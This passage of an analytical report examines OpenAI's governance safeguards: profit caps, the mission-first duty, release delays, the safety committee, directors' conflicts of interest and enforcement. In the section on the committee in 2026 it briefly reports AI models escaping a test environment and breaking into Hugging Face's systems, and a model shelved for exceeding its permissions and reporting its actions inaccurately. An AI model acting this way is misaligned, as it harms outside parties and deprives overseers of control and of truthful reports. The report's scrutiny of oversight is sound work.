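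If OpenAI is a moderate success, the nonprofit is far better off with shares. Under the 2023 ceilings, the old terms become better for the nonprofit once total payouts pass about $363 billion. After ten years of increases in the ceilings, that threshold rises to roughly $2.25 trillion. These calculations leave out the warrant, the investors who joined after 2023, and any dilution of the nonprofit's 26% stake. The stake has probably been diluted already, because by May 2026 OpenAI's representatives valued it at close to $200 billion, about 23% of the company's $852 billion valuation.

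If the 20% rule had already made the cap largely ineffective by 2025, the nonprofit had less to lose in the restructuring. The table shows that, at a total payout of $1 trillion, ten years of increases would have cut its entitlement from $731 billion to $22 billion. Critics who believe the rule had this effect therefore cannot also count the full above-cap profits as a loss from October 2025.

Critics reply that the largest outcomes matter most. Obsolete used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, nearly all of that would have gone to the nonprofit, and less than 1% to Microsoft. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, called it "deeply silly" to base a valuation on that projection, partly because extra profits are worth less and less. But he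 maintained that profits beyond $1 trillion make up most of the money OpenAI makes across its possible futures.

His point holds even if the probability is small. If OpenAI were worth $30.9 trillion, the nonprofit would receive about $22.6 trillion less from a 26% stake than under the 2023 ceilings. A 1% chance of that outcome is an expected loss of about $226 billion, more than the whole stake was worth in October 2025. The calculation leaves out the warrant, the 20% rule and the years of waiting, each of which would reduce the loss. It also rests on the untested assumption that a company of that size would hand over tens of trillions of dollars to a charity.

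Mowshowitz also thinks that control of the for-profit alone was worth 20% to 40% of the company, according to Obsolete. On that view, the 26% stake barely covered the value of control and left nothing for the above-cap profits. But the nonprofit kept part of its control, so it was not owed full compensation for it.

The warrant is supposed to make up for some of the lost upside. It pays if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares the nonprofit receives. The Information reported that these shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company were valued at $5 trillion.

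A more recent article, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), reports that at the end of 2025 the nonprofit held equity worth $140.2 billion and rights to shares worth $26.8 billion. If those rights are the warrant, the warrant added about a fifth to the value of the stake. Any valuation of the warrant depends heavily on assumptions about how much the share price will swing over 15 years.

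Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed where the public might need caution, because it pays off only if the share price rises tenfold by a deadline. The old terms had a similar flaw, since the nonprofit received almost nothing until OpenAI had earned hundreds of billions for everyone else. But they set no deadline, so delaying a few years for safety would have postponed the nonprofit's money without cancelling it. The 20% rule would still have made the delay costly.

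A proper valuation would need details that OpenAI has not published, including the profit caps for investors other than Microsoft, the terms for those who invested in 2024 and 2025, and the number of shares the warrant can yield. It would also need the profit forecasts that OpenAI gave its investors. Not For Private Gain said it would be pleased if those forecasts showed that the shares and the warrant together matched what the nonprofit had given up, but thought this unlikely.

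## The duty to put the mission first in research and release decisions

The mission-first duty applied from 2019 to every choice about what to build and when to release it, so it could have affected decisions for more than six years. The profit cap, by contrast, could matter only once OpenAI made a profit.

### Who could use the clause

OpenAI wrote in the operating agreement that the for-profit "exists to advance" the nonprofit's mission, as Not For Private Gain noted, and it ranked that mission and the Charter above profit. The clause's effect depended on who wanted to use it.

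| Who | Against whom | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's directors | The for-profit's managers | Order them to delay or drop a product, without going to court |
| The for-profit's managers | Investors or employees who complained of lost profit | Answer that the contract put the mission first |
| Investors and employees | The for-profit | Object that it had favoured profit, though they would gain little by winning |
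| The attorneys general | The nonprofit's directors | Act under charity law if the directors neglected the mission |

Under the clause, therefore, directors who wanted to give up revenue for safety had little to fear from investors, but a researcher who thought the directors careless had no practical way to make them act.

The clause also left open what the mission required. OpenAI has long argued that gradual releases help society adapt to AI and that revenue pays for research. If so, an early release serves the mission, and there is no conflict for the clause to settle. The Charter is a little more specific. In it, OpenAI says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promises to avoid uses of AI that harm people or unduly concentrate power, but the Charter sets no test that a model must pass before release.

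A delay does not prove that the duty was working, because companies without such a clause delay products too. Google held back its chatbot in 2022, partly out of concern for its reputation. Better evidence would be a decision that cost OpenAI money, that an ordinary competitor would not have made, and that someone in charge justified by citing the mission.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. Altman replied that he disagreed with her recollection and that OpenAI had discussed its release plans with the board. Both could be right if the directors knew the general plan but not the product or the date.

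ChatGPT's launch did not obviously breach the mission-first duty. No known rule required the board to approve each product, and OpenAI expected little from what it called a research preview. But ChatGPT turned OpenAI into a consumer business within months. The board was responsible for the mission, but no procedure had brought the decision to it, and it could hardly enforce the duty on a launch it didn't know about.

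The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo a year later concerned an existing procedure, review by the Deployment Safety Board. Toner testified that Altman had told the directors the model could skip this review. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati similarly testified that Altman had told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no".

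David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts, and the jury never ruled on it. No witness is on record saying that a review would have stopped GPT-4 Turbo. The episode is good evidence that a chief executive could keep the directors from knowing whether OpenAI was following its safety rules, but weaker evidence that OpenAI put profit above safety in that release.

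The directors eventually reacted by dismissing Altman. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner as explaining that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that included Altman's "resistance of board oversight". No public account shows the directors using the mission-first duty to stop either product.

### GPT-4o and the computing power promised for safety

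OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported employees' complaints that the safety team had to fit its tests into about a week to meet the launch date. One employee said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

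GPT-4o passed the tests, and OpenAI later published a "medium" risk rating for it, which was low enough for release under the company's rules. Nobody showed that OpenAI had released a model that failed, so the complaint is about the schedule. The schedule still matters, because testers with a week before a fixed launch will find it hard to report a problem that takes a month to investigate. If the employees' account is accurate, the launch date determined how much safety testing OpenAI did, when under the mission-first duty the testing should have determined the launch date. Their account is anonymous, however, and OpenAI disputes what it implies.

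The dispute over computing power is a more direct test. In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power.

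Strictly, OpenAI had until 2027 to keep the promise, because it had not said how much the team would get each year. But it dissolved the team after about ten months, days before the board created a new safety committee (Fortune, 2024).

Leike resigned that same month. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was unusually well placed to know, but he was also competing with other teams for scarce computing power, and the head of almost any research group would like more. Still, his complaint fits Fortune's report, and he made it before OpenAI lifted the exit terms that discouraged public criticism.

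The mission-first clause makes this case harder for OpenAI to excuse. OpenAI's investors had agreed to put the mission ahead of their returns, so management could not argue, as an ordinary company might, that its duty to shareholders kept it from giving a fifth of its computers to research that earns nothing. Management was free to give the team what it had promised but evidently preferred other uses, and no public account describes the board intervening. Of all the decisions before the restructuring, this one best supports the view that the duty was hollow.

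OpenAI could answer that product development also served the mission, since it paid for later safety work, or that other teams took over the research. But according to Piedmont Exedra, Rosie Campbell, who worked on the AGI Readiness team until OpenAI dissolved it in late 2024, testified that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without such work. When OpenAI's side raised the company's need for massive computing power, she agreed that commercial products needed it but said the mission might not.

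### Releases that OpenAI delayed or staged

OpenAI's best-known staged release was GPT-2, a text generator. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version, citing the risk of misuse, and it released the full model that November. The decision to withhold the full model came a month before OpenAI announced the for-profit, so the mission-first clause cannot have caused it. It does show that OpenAI was willing to hold back a model before it had products to sell or many investors to satisfy.

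GPT-4 is a more useful case because by then OpenAI had a commercial partner waiting for the model. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, then spent months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. OpenAI said in the accompanying safety document that it had asked expert forecasters how the release might speed up competition between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that effect, but OpenAI released the model without the extra delay.

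In its Charter, OpenAI expresses concern about AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It paid for advice about this concern, which few companies would have done, but the advice did not persuade it to wait. The Charter seems to have influenced what OpenAI studied before the release more than when it released the model. OpenAI may have had good reasons not to wait, such as learning from public use while the models were still fairly weak, but it did not explain how it weighed them against the forecast.

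In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone would be able to download. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests. It released the model in early August. Nobody can take back weights once they are public, so any careful company would have had reason to test the model again, and OpenAI gave up little by delaying a free product for a few weeks.

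All of these delays could have happened without a legal duty. The duty may still have helped without leaving evidence, because managers may find it easier to wait when they know investors cannot sue over lost profit. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the charitable mission had "remained its North Star". Minutes showing that directors or managers chose a later date because of the Charter would support that claim far better than the delays themselves.

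### What twelve former employees told the court

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them. The twelve had worked there at various times between 2018 and 2024, and included research leads, policy leads and technical staff. According to The Decoder, they said nonprofit control was more than a symbol and was a critical condition of their involvement.

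Their most specific evidence is about recruitment. According to Firstpost, they said OpenAI often used its structure to attract staff and regularly assured employees that nonprofit control was "critical" to its purpose. They also said that at a staff meeting in late 2020, Altman presented the nonprofit's oversight as the guarantee that safety and public benefit would come before short-term gain.

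OpenAI's leaders described nonprofit control to staff as a "crucial part" of its overall strategy. This general description includes no example of the duty to put the mission first delaying a product or stopping a contract.

Even if the board never gave an order, the structure could have changed OpenAI's conduct by attracting people who cared about safety and brought that concern to their daily work. The departures of 2024 would then have weakened the safeguard without any change to the documents. But Todor Markov, one of the twelve, called Altman "a person of low integrity" and came to believe that OpenAI had used the Charter as a smokescreen to attract idealistic staff while doing nothing to check the company's growth. On his reading, the structure's success in recruiting them is evidence that it was hollow.

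The judge refused to accept the brief, writing that it contained "factual assertions" and did not help the court with the legal questions then before it. This procedural decision left the former employees' statements untested. Campbell, one of those employees, later testified at the trial and was cross-examined, but most of the others have not done so.

The twelve former employees' testimony is strong evidence of what leaders promised employees and how at least some employees understood the promise, but it cannot show what the directors discussed among themselves. All twelve had left before the final year of the old structure and had chosen to oppose the restructuring, so they may not be typical of the staff they worked with.

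### The promise to stop competing

The stop-and-assist commitment would have been the most demanding application of the mission-first duty, because OpenAI would have had to give up its own attempt to build AGI. Under the Charter, the commitment might apply when, for example, another project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements.

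OpenAI never announced that another project had met the Charter's condition, and it never stopped competing with one. It came closest to merging with a safety-minded rival in its talks with Anthropic during the November 2023 crisis, but those talks arose because OpenAI lacked a leader. Sutskever does not mention the Charter's promise in his account of them.

A promise is not necessarily hollow just because the occasion to keep it has never arisen. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, addressed to the attorneys general, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". If OpenAI's leaders believed this, they might well have helped a rival that was clearly ahead.

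However, the Charter left OpenAI a lot of room to decide that no rival qualified. It names no outside judge, so OpenAI would assess its own competitor's values, caution and progress, while its staff and investors stood to lose a great deal if the competitor qualified. The promise also assumes that one project will pull ahead. When several companies are close together, each can say that it might still finish first.

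By September 2026 this was a practical question. Not For Private Gain cited an interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. On that timetable, rivals with comparable models could also have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. The campaign found that the promise was still in the published Charter but saw little sign of how OpenAI now regarded it, and asked the company to describe any steps it had taken to prepare. A method for judging how close rivals were, agreed in advance, would have made the promise considerably more credible.

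### The board's right to reverse a release

In December 2023, a month after Altman's return, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing models for dangerous abilities. Management would decide whether a model was safe enough to release, and the board could reverse the decision. The board's power to do so added little legally, since the directors already controlled the for-profit. The framework was useful in practice because it required reports to the board, which might have prevented another dispute like the one over GPT-4 Turbo.

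No public record shows the board reversing a decision under this rule. Management's decisions may have been acceptable, or the directors may have lacked the knowledge or the will to challenge them.

On 28 May 2024 the board formed the Safety and Security Committee. At first it could only make recommendations to the full board, and OpenAI (2024) listed Altman among its four members, so the chief executive was helping to supervise his own safety decisions. In September 2024 Altman left the committee, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the committee gained the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. In its post on the changes, OpenAI said that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a new model released that month.

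The best evidence that the committee used its authority is Kolter's sworn testimony in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice. He added that its requests for information had delayed releases on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. A committee of the nonprofit had therefore changed when OpenAI released products, and no one has documented that much effect from the mission-first clause alone.

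Kolter did not say publicly which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what had worried the committee. The dates of the two requests matter most, because if they came before October 2025, they are the clearest known case of nonprofit control constraining a release under the 2019 structure, whereas later requests would be evidence only about the new structure. The lack of resistance could mean that management respected the committee, or that the delays were too short to be worth contesting.

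It is also unclear how much the legal duty explains the delays. The committee's members owed their duty to the mission, so they had no obligation to weigh lost sales against safety. But a safety committee at an aircraft manufacturer might also ask for more data before a launch. A delay that OpenAI's managers opposed on commercial grounds and the committee insisted on anyway would distinguish the effect of the duty from ordinary caution.

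### The committee in 2026

The restructuring replaced the mission-first duty with one limited to safety and security, but kept the committee and its power to halt a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee played any part in the decisions that led to the incident, or whether OpenAI had told it about earlier warning signs. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation. The power to halt a release would not have prevented this incident, because OpenAI had not released the models to the public. The committee would have needed to know how OpenAI was testing the models and to step in during testing.

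OpenAI said it then stopped certain training runs for two weeks and held back some larger ones until 28 August while it set stricter requirements. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached a "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. Altman said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI's rival Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on.

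In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether it stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

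This is a better example of restraint than the earlier delays. OpenAI gave up a scheduled release of a model meant for ChatGPT and its coding product, for a stated safety reason, while preparing to sell shares to the public. But *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, and neither that article nor OpenAI's published statement credited the committee. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) praised the outcome but called it a "seemingly unilateral" decision by the company and objected to leaving such choices to a private business.

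OpenAI also had reasons for caution that had nothing to do with its nonprofit. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the government had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, and to let officials approve access customer by customer. The shelving of GPT-6.1 shows that OpenAI could still put safety ahead of a launch date, but these other reasons make it poor evidence that the committee made OpenAI do so. The committee may still have influenced the decision without using its power, if management acted first because it expected the committee to object.

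The committee's ability to act on its own is in doubt. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them supervise the for-profit. At the trial, board chair Bret Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the for-profit as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year after the settlement, grants only that the committee "technically exists on paper". That understates the committee's role, given Kolter's testimony about the delays.

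The nonprofit added to the committee's expertise in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment work until 2021. The OpenAI Foundation said the committee governs safety and security practices across OpenAI. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the public to judge companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

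A month later, three dismissed safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, appealed to the committee and two other oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work openly with outside experts. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. Whoever is right, the committee, much like the 2023 board, depends on staff who are willing to bring it bad news.

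Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and why the committee delayed models, what it knew before the Hugging Face incident, and what staff and access it has. The reasons for the two formal delays would be the most useful, especially if managers had wanted to release the models sooner.

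## Rules on directors' financial interests

The duty to put the mission first depended on directors who would not profit from neglecting it. Two of OpenAI's 2019 rules therefore limited directors with a financial stake in the for-profit to a minority of the board and barred them from voting on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

Both rules covered only what OpenAI called "financial stakes in the partnership". Profit participation units counted as a stake, but owning a third of a company selling electricity to OpenAI did not, so a director with that holding could vote on the contract under these rules. Charity law still required directors to be loyal to the nonprofit, but that general standard does not automatically bar a director from voting.

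### The boards of 2019, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI had eight directors in March 2019, so at most three could hold stakes. Brockman and Sutskever worked for the for-profit and presumably received units. Reid Hoffman and Altman are harder to classify. Hoffman's charitable foundation had invested, but he would not personally receive its returns. Altman had no direct equity, but Bloomberg reported that at the 2026 trial he confirmed an indirect interest in OpenAI through the start-up investor Y Combinator. If he already had that interest in 2019, and if OpenAI had counted all four men as holding stakes, half the board would have held them, in breach of OpenAI's own rule. OpenAI has not published how it counted.

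In *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* (May 2023), Altman said that the board "remains majority independent" and that independent directors held no OpenAI equity. That November, two of the six directors, Brockman and Sutskever, held equity directly, so the board had an independent majority unless Altman's indirect interest counted.

The voting rule is harder to apply. Sutskever voted both to dismiss Altman and to reinstate him, while a sale of employee shares depended on the outcome. Read strictly, the rule might have excluded him from both votes and left the decisions to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. No public account describes anyone raising the point.

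Brockman had another financial tie that neither rule covered. The American Bazaar quotes an email, read out at the trial, in which the head of Musk's family office wrote that Altman had given Brockman a percentage of Altman's family office and predicted that Brockman would have "greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Asked whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that." If he held this share while he chaired the board, he had a financial link to the chief executive he was supposed to supervise.

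OpenAI's directors in 2023 also knew little about Altman's other investments. Jin and Clark (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Side Hustles Blur the Line*, reported that the directors had worried about possible conflicts before they dismissed him. A board cannot enforce a voting ban against an interest it does not know about, and the rules OpenAI published in 2019 did not require directors to disclose outside holdings.

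By March 2024 Brockman and Sutskever had left the board. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) lists seven members, and only Altman worked for OpenAI. By the 2019 standard, this board seemed to have fewer conflicts of interest than earlier ones, but several members ran technology companies, including Bret Taylor, D'Angelo and Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Simo served while the board was pursuing the restructuring, and OpenAI later hired her as chief executive of its applications business.

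The new board tried to address outside interests. *OpenAI's Sam Altman Returns to Board After Investigation* reported that it issued a new conflict-of-interest policy when Altman rejoined. It also created an audit committee to review directors' and officers' conflicts, according to a letter to Altman from the House Oversight Committee (2026). The House committee is investigating the matter and asked for the audit committee's records. OpenAI had not disclosed how the audit committee worked, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found that the policy's details were still private.

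### The dispute over who was independent

On its structure page, OpenAI describes every director except Altman as independent. In 2023, Altman tied independence to holding no OpenAI equity. Under the 2025 agreement with California, an independent director cannot be an employee or manager, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment.

Obsolete argued in October 2025 that four of the eight directors of the new public benefit corporation plausibly failed this test. Altman was an employee. Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi each ran a business that bought from OpenAI or stood to gain from its growth. If Obsolete was right, the other four made up only half the board, but the agreement required a majority to pass. Larry Summers, one of those other four, had left by the time The Information listed the board late that year, which would have reduced the count to three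 of seven.

In July 2026 OpenAI added two more directors whose companies were its customers. Not For Private Gain then counted commercial ties among six of the nonprofit's ten directors:

| Director | Tie |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
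| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY, a customer |

All six also sat on the PBC's nine-member board. The campaign rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the independence condition, but accepted that it met a narrow version of the condition because Altman was the only director who worked at OpenAI.

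These ties differ in strength. A large bank could replace OpenAI's models without much harm, whereas a company that builds its products on them depends on OpenAI's prices and release dates. Customers would rather pay less, so they don't share investors' interest in high profits. But they generally want better models soon, so a customer on the board may be reluctant to hold back a release. Ogunlesi's tie creates a similar incentive, because a data-centre fund gains when AI companies expand. OpenAI could answer part of the criticism by publishing how much each company pays it and what share of that company's business relies on OpenAI's models.

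### Altman's holdings in companies that dealt with OpenAI

On 12 May 2026 Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), the three largest holdings at the end of 2025 were $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing, for a total of about $2.6 billion. GeekWire, citing financial disclosures in the case, puts the Helion stake at roughly $1.65 billion, or a third of the company.

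The main transactions fall on both sides of the recapitalization:

| Company | Altman's stake | Transaction | Before or after October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Over $600 million when it listed in 2024; sold by the end of 2025 | Content partnership, May 2024 | Before |
| Helion | About $1.7 billion | Agreement on future energy supply, 2024 | Before |
| Cerebras | $3.2 million | Computing contract worth at least $10 billion, signed in late 2025 or early 2026 | After |
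| Helion | About $1.7 billion | Proposed OpenAI investment of about $500 million, reported in April 2026 | After |

Accounts of the contract with Cerebras, an AI chipmaker, differ on its date and size. *OpenAI Report Card* dates it to about two months after the October agreement and puts it at $20 billion. The American Bazaar describes a deal signed in 2026 for up to 750 megawatts of computing power, worth more than $10 billion over three years. The companies may have enlarged the contract, or announced it some weeks after signing.

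Altman's stake in Cerebras was small, less than a five-hundredth of his Helion stake. But *OpenAI Report Card* found that Brockman and D'Angelo also held shares, so two of the directors responsible for OpenAI had money in the supplier. According to Glitchwire's *What OpenAI Saw in Cerebras*, Altman and Brockman first invested in 2017, the same year they pushed for a deal between Cerebras and OpenAI, and didn't tell Musk, who was then a director. Brockman testified that the overlap "wasn't something on my mind". If that account is right, two of OpenAI's leaders had faced this kind of conflict two years before OpenAI adopted rules that didn't address it.

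Helion is the more serious case because so much of Altman's wealth depends on it. He first invested in 2015 and put in another $375 million in 2021. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. The companies signed their first agreement in 2024. Altman chaired Helion's board until March 2026, when he stepped down as the companies explored a larger agreement. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) also reports his role as chair.

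Jin and Clark reported that Altman later asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, which had fallen behind on its technical promises and begun to run short of cash. The House Oversight Committee quotes their figure of about $35 billion for Helion's value under the proposal, more than six times its previous valuation of $5.4 billion. A one-third stake would have been worth over $11 billion on paper, before allowing for new shares. Jin and Clark also reported that some employees avoided the Slack channel set up to discuss the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court.

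### Altman's reply on recusal

Altman said he consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. On the 2024 agreement, he testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. That answers the charge that he negotiated with himself, but it doesn't remove all his influence, because he had already recommended Helion and OpenAI's negotiators presumably knew that their chief executive owned much of it.

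Altman described a looser arrangement for the Reddit deal. Molo accused him of leading the negotiations despite an "obvious conflict". According to Reuters, Altman replied that the board was to approve any final terms and that he "had other people in the room with me", and he called this a standard corporate recusal. Those arrangements could stop a bad deal, but if Altman was in the room, he had not withdrawn from the negotiations. The directors would also have needed independent advice to know whether better terms were available.

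A conflict of interest does not show that OpenAI got a bad deal. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity and computing power, and Altman might have backed the same companies even if he had no stake in them. The press accounts of the trial do not show that OpenAI overpaid, and the court never decided whether the transactions were proper. Board minutes would be much better evidence of how well recusal worked if they recorded who left the room, what alternatives the directors considered and whether they changed any terms.

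### The independence rule of 2025

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent. Unlike the 2019 rules, its ban on any compromising "relationship or interest" is broad enough to cover a stake in Helion or a customer relationship. The PBC must also have conflict-of-interest policies, and only independent directors may sit on its audit, pay and nominating committees.

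A director counts as independent "in the determination of the PBC Board", so the board judges its own members. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the board would read the standard too narrowly, and asked the attorneys general to check its decisions. The 2019 test was cruder but left less room for interpretation, because it depended only on whether a director owned units. The agreement doesn't limit how many directors may own OpenAI stock, and it has no automatic voting ban like the one from 2019. OpenAI's unpublished policies may include such a limit and ban.

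### The overlap of the two boards

In the recapitalization, OpenAI gave the for-profit its own board, made up of all the nonprofit's directors except Zico Kolter. OpenAI said the overlap would "avoid fragmented governance".

Directors who sit on both boards must consider only the mission when they act for the nonprofit. When they act for the PBC, they must also weigh shareholders' interests, except on safety and security. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in the arrangement. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise Not For Private Gain, told Obsolete that the arrangement significantly undermined the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss the PBC's directors. The nonprofit's directors would mostly be deciding whether to dismiss themselves.

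Todor Markov thought the problem was somewhat smaller, because the directors' duty to the mission gives the attorneys general a way to intervene. The agreement also requires yearly training on the two sets of duties, provided by the PBC's own compliance officer and outside lawyers. Directors can learn from this training which duty applies, but the nonprofit still lacks a separate group of people to challenge the PBC's decisions.

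The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have a second director serve on the nonprofit's board alone. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who attends the PBC's board as a non-voting observer. Two of the nonprofit's eleven directors then served on its board alone. *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum but accepted that it met the condition. There was some doubt about whether a new director qualified, because the agreement called for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) and OpenAI had said that a director would "transition" to the nonprofit alone. Because Christiano was new, nobody had to leave the PBC's board.

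Christiano and Kolter can argue for safety without owing a duty to the PBC's shareholders, and both sit on the committee that can halt a release. On the full board, however, the other nine members can outvote them.

### A narrow safeguard that OpenAI apparently kept

There is no clear evidence that OpenAI broke either 2019 rule, but it would be hard for outsiders to tell because OpenAI has not published its directors' past holdings or how they voted. The largest decision under the voting rule was the board's unanimous approval of the recapitalization. OpenAI has not said whether Altman took part or whether anyone considered his indirect interest.

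The safeguard was weak by design because it covered only direct stakes in OpenAI, not other ways to profit from its decisions. This mattered less in 2019, when OpenAI had no commercial products. As OpenAI grew, it signed contracts large enough to transform its suppliers, and a director could gain more from one of those contracts than from a modest holding of OpenAI units. The rules therefore protected the mission less each year, even though their wording stayed the same.

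The view that the 2025 restructuring only formalized an existing weakness therefore fits this safeguard fairly well. The new standard covers more kinds of conflict than the old one. The greater loss came from the second board, which gave nearly all of the nonprofit's directors a new duty to consider shareholders.

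## Enforcement by attorneys general, tax authorities and courts

Outsiders could seldom see how OpenAI's directors handled their conflicts of interest, so enforcing the 2019 safeguards depended on people with the power to investigate and sue. Besides the directors, these were the attorneys general of Delaware and California and, on tax questions, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). No public record shows either attorney general or the IRS challenging the 2019 structure in its first five years. When OpenAI later tried to end nonprofit control, the two attorneys general helped to stop it.

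### What the law asks of a charity that runs a business

In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz write that OpenAI was a charity first, however much its business was worth. Its directors could dissolve the nonprofit or change its purposes, but they would typically have to notify regulators, and either way its existing assets had to stay in charitable use.

Tax law lets a charity own a business and bring in private investors as long as the arrangement still serves the charity's purposes. In a 1998 ruling on hospitals, the IRS compared two joint ventures between a charity and a for-profit company. In one, the charity chose most of the board, and the board's duty to the community's health overrode any duty to make money for the owners. The IRS let that charity keep its tax exemption. In the other, each partner chose half the board, and the charity lost its exemption.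 OpenAI's 2019 structure resembled the approved venture because it combined nonprofit control with the mission-first clause. The clause probably helped protect OpenAI's tax exemption as well as warn investors.

In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI argued that a charity may let investors and employees profit if it keeps control of the mission. It compared itself to Mozilla, whose charitable foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. The comparison supports the legality of OpenAI's structure, but the Mozilla Foundation owns its company outright, while OpenAI had investors and employees who stood to gain billions if profit came first.

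Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warned that the for-profit might put making money ahead of the charitable purpose, and called protecting that purpose "likely to be a heroic task". They also doubted that regulators could do much, because state and federal budgets were depleted.

The IRS was also poorly equipped for the job because its main sanction is to revoke a charity's exemption, which would have cost the nonprofit money without making the business any safer. The IRS keeps its examinations confidential, so it may have examined OpenAI without the public knowing.

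### Five years without visible enforcement

The table runs from March 2019, when OpenAI announced the for-profit, to September 2024, when news spread that it planned to end nonprofit control.

| Who | What they could do | Known use in that period |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's directors | Overrule or dismiss managers | Dismissed Altman in November 2023, then reinstated him |
| California's attorney general | Investigate, sue the directors, seek dissolution | An investigation that apparently began in spring 2024 |
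| Delaware's attorney general | Investigate and sue on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries | None |
| The IRS | Revoke the tax exemption | None made public |
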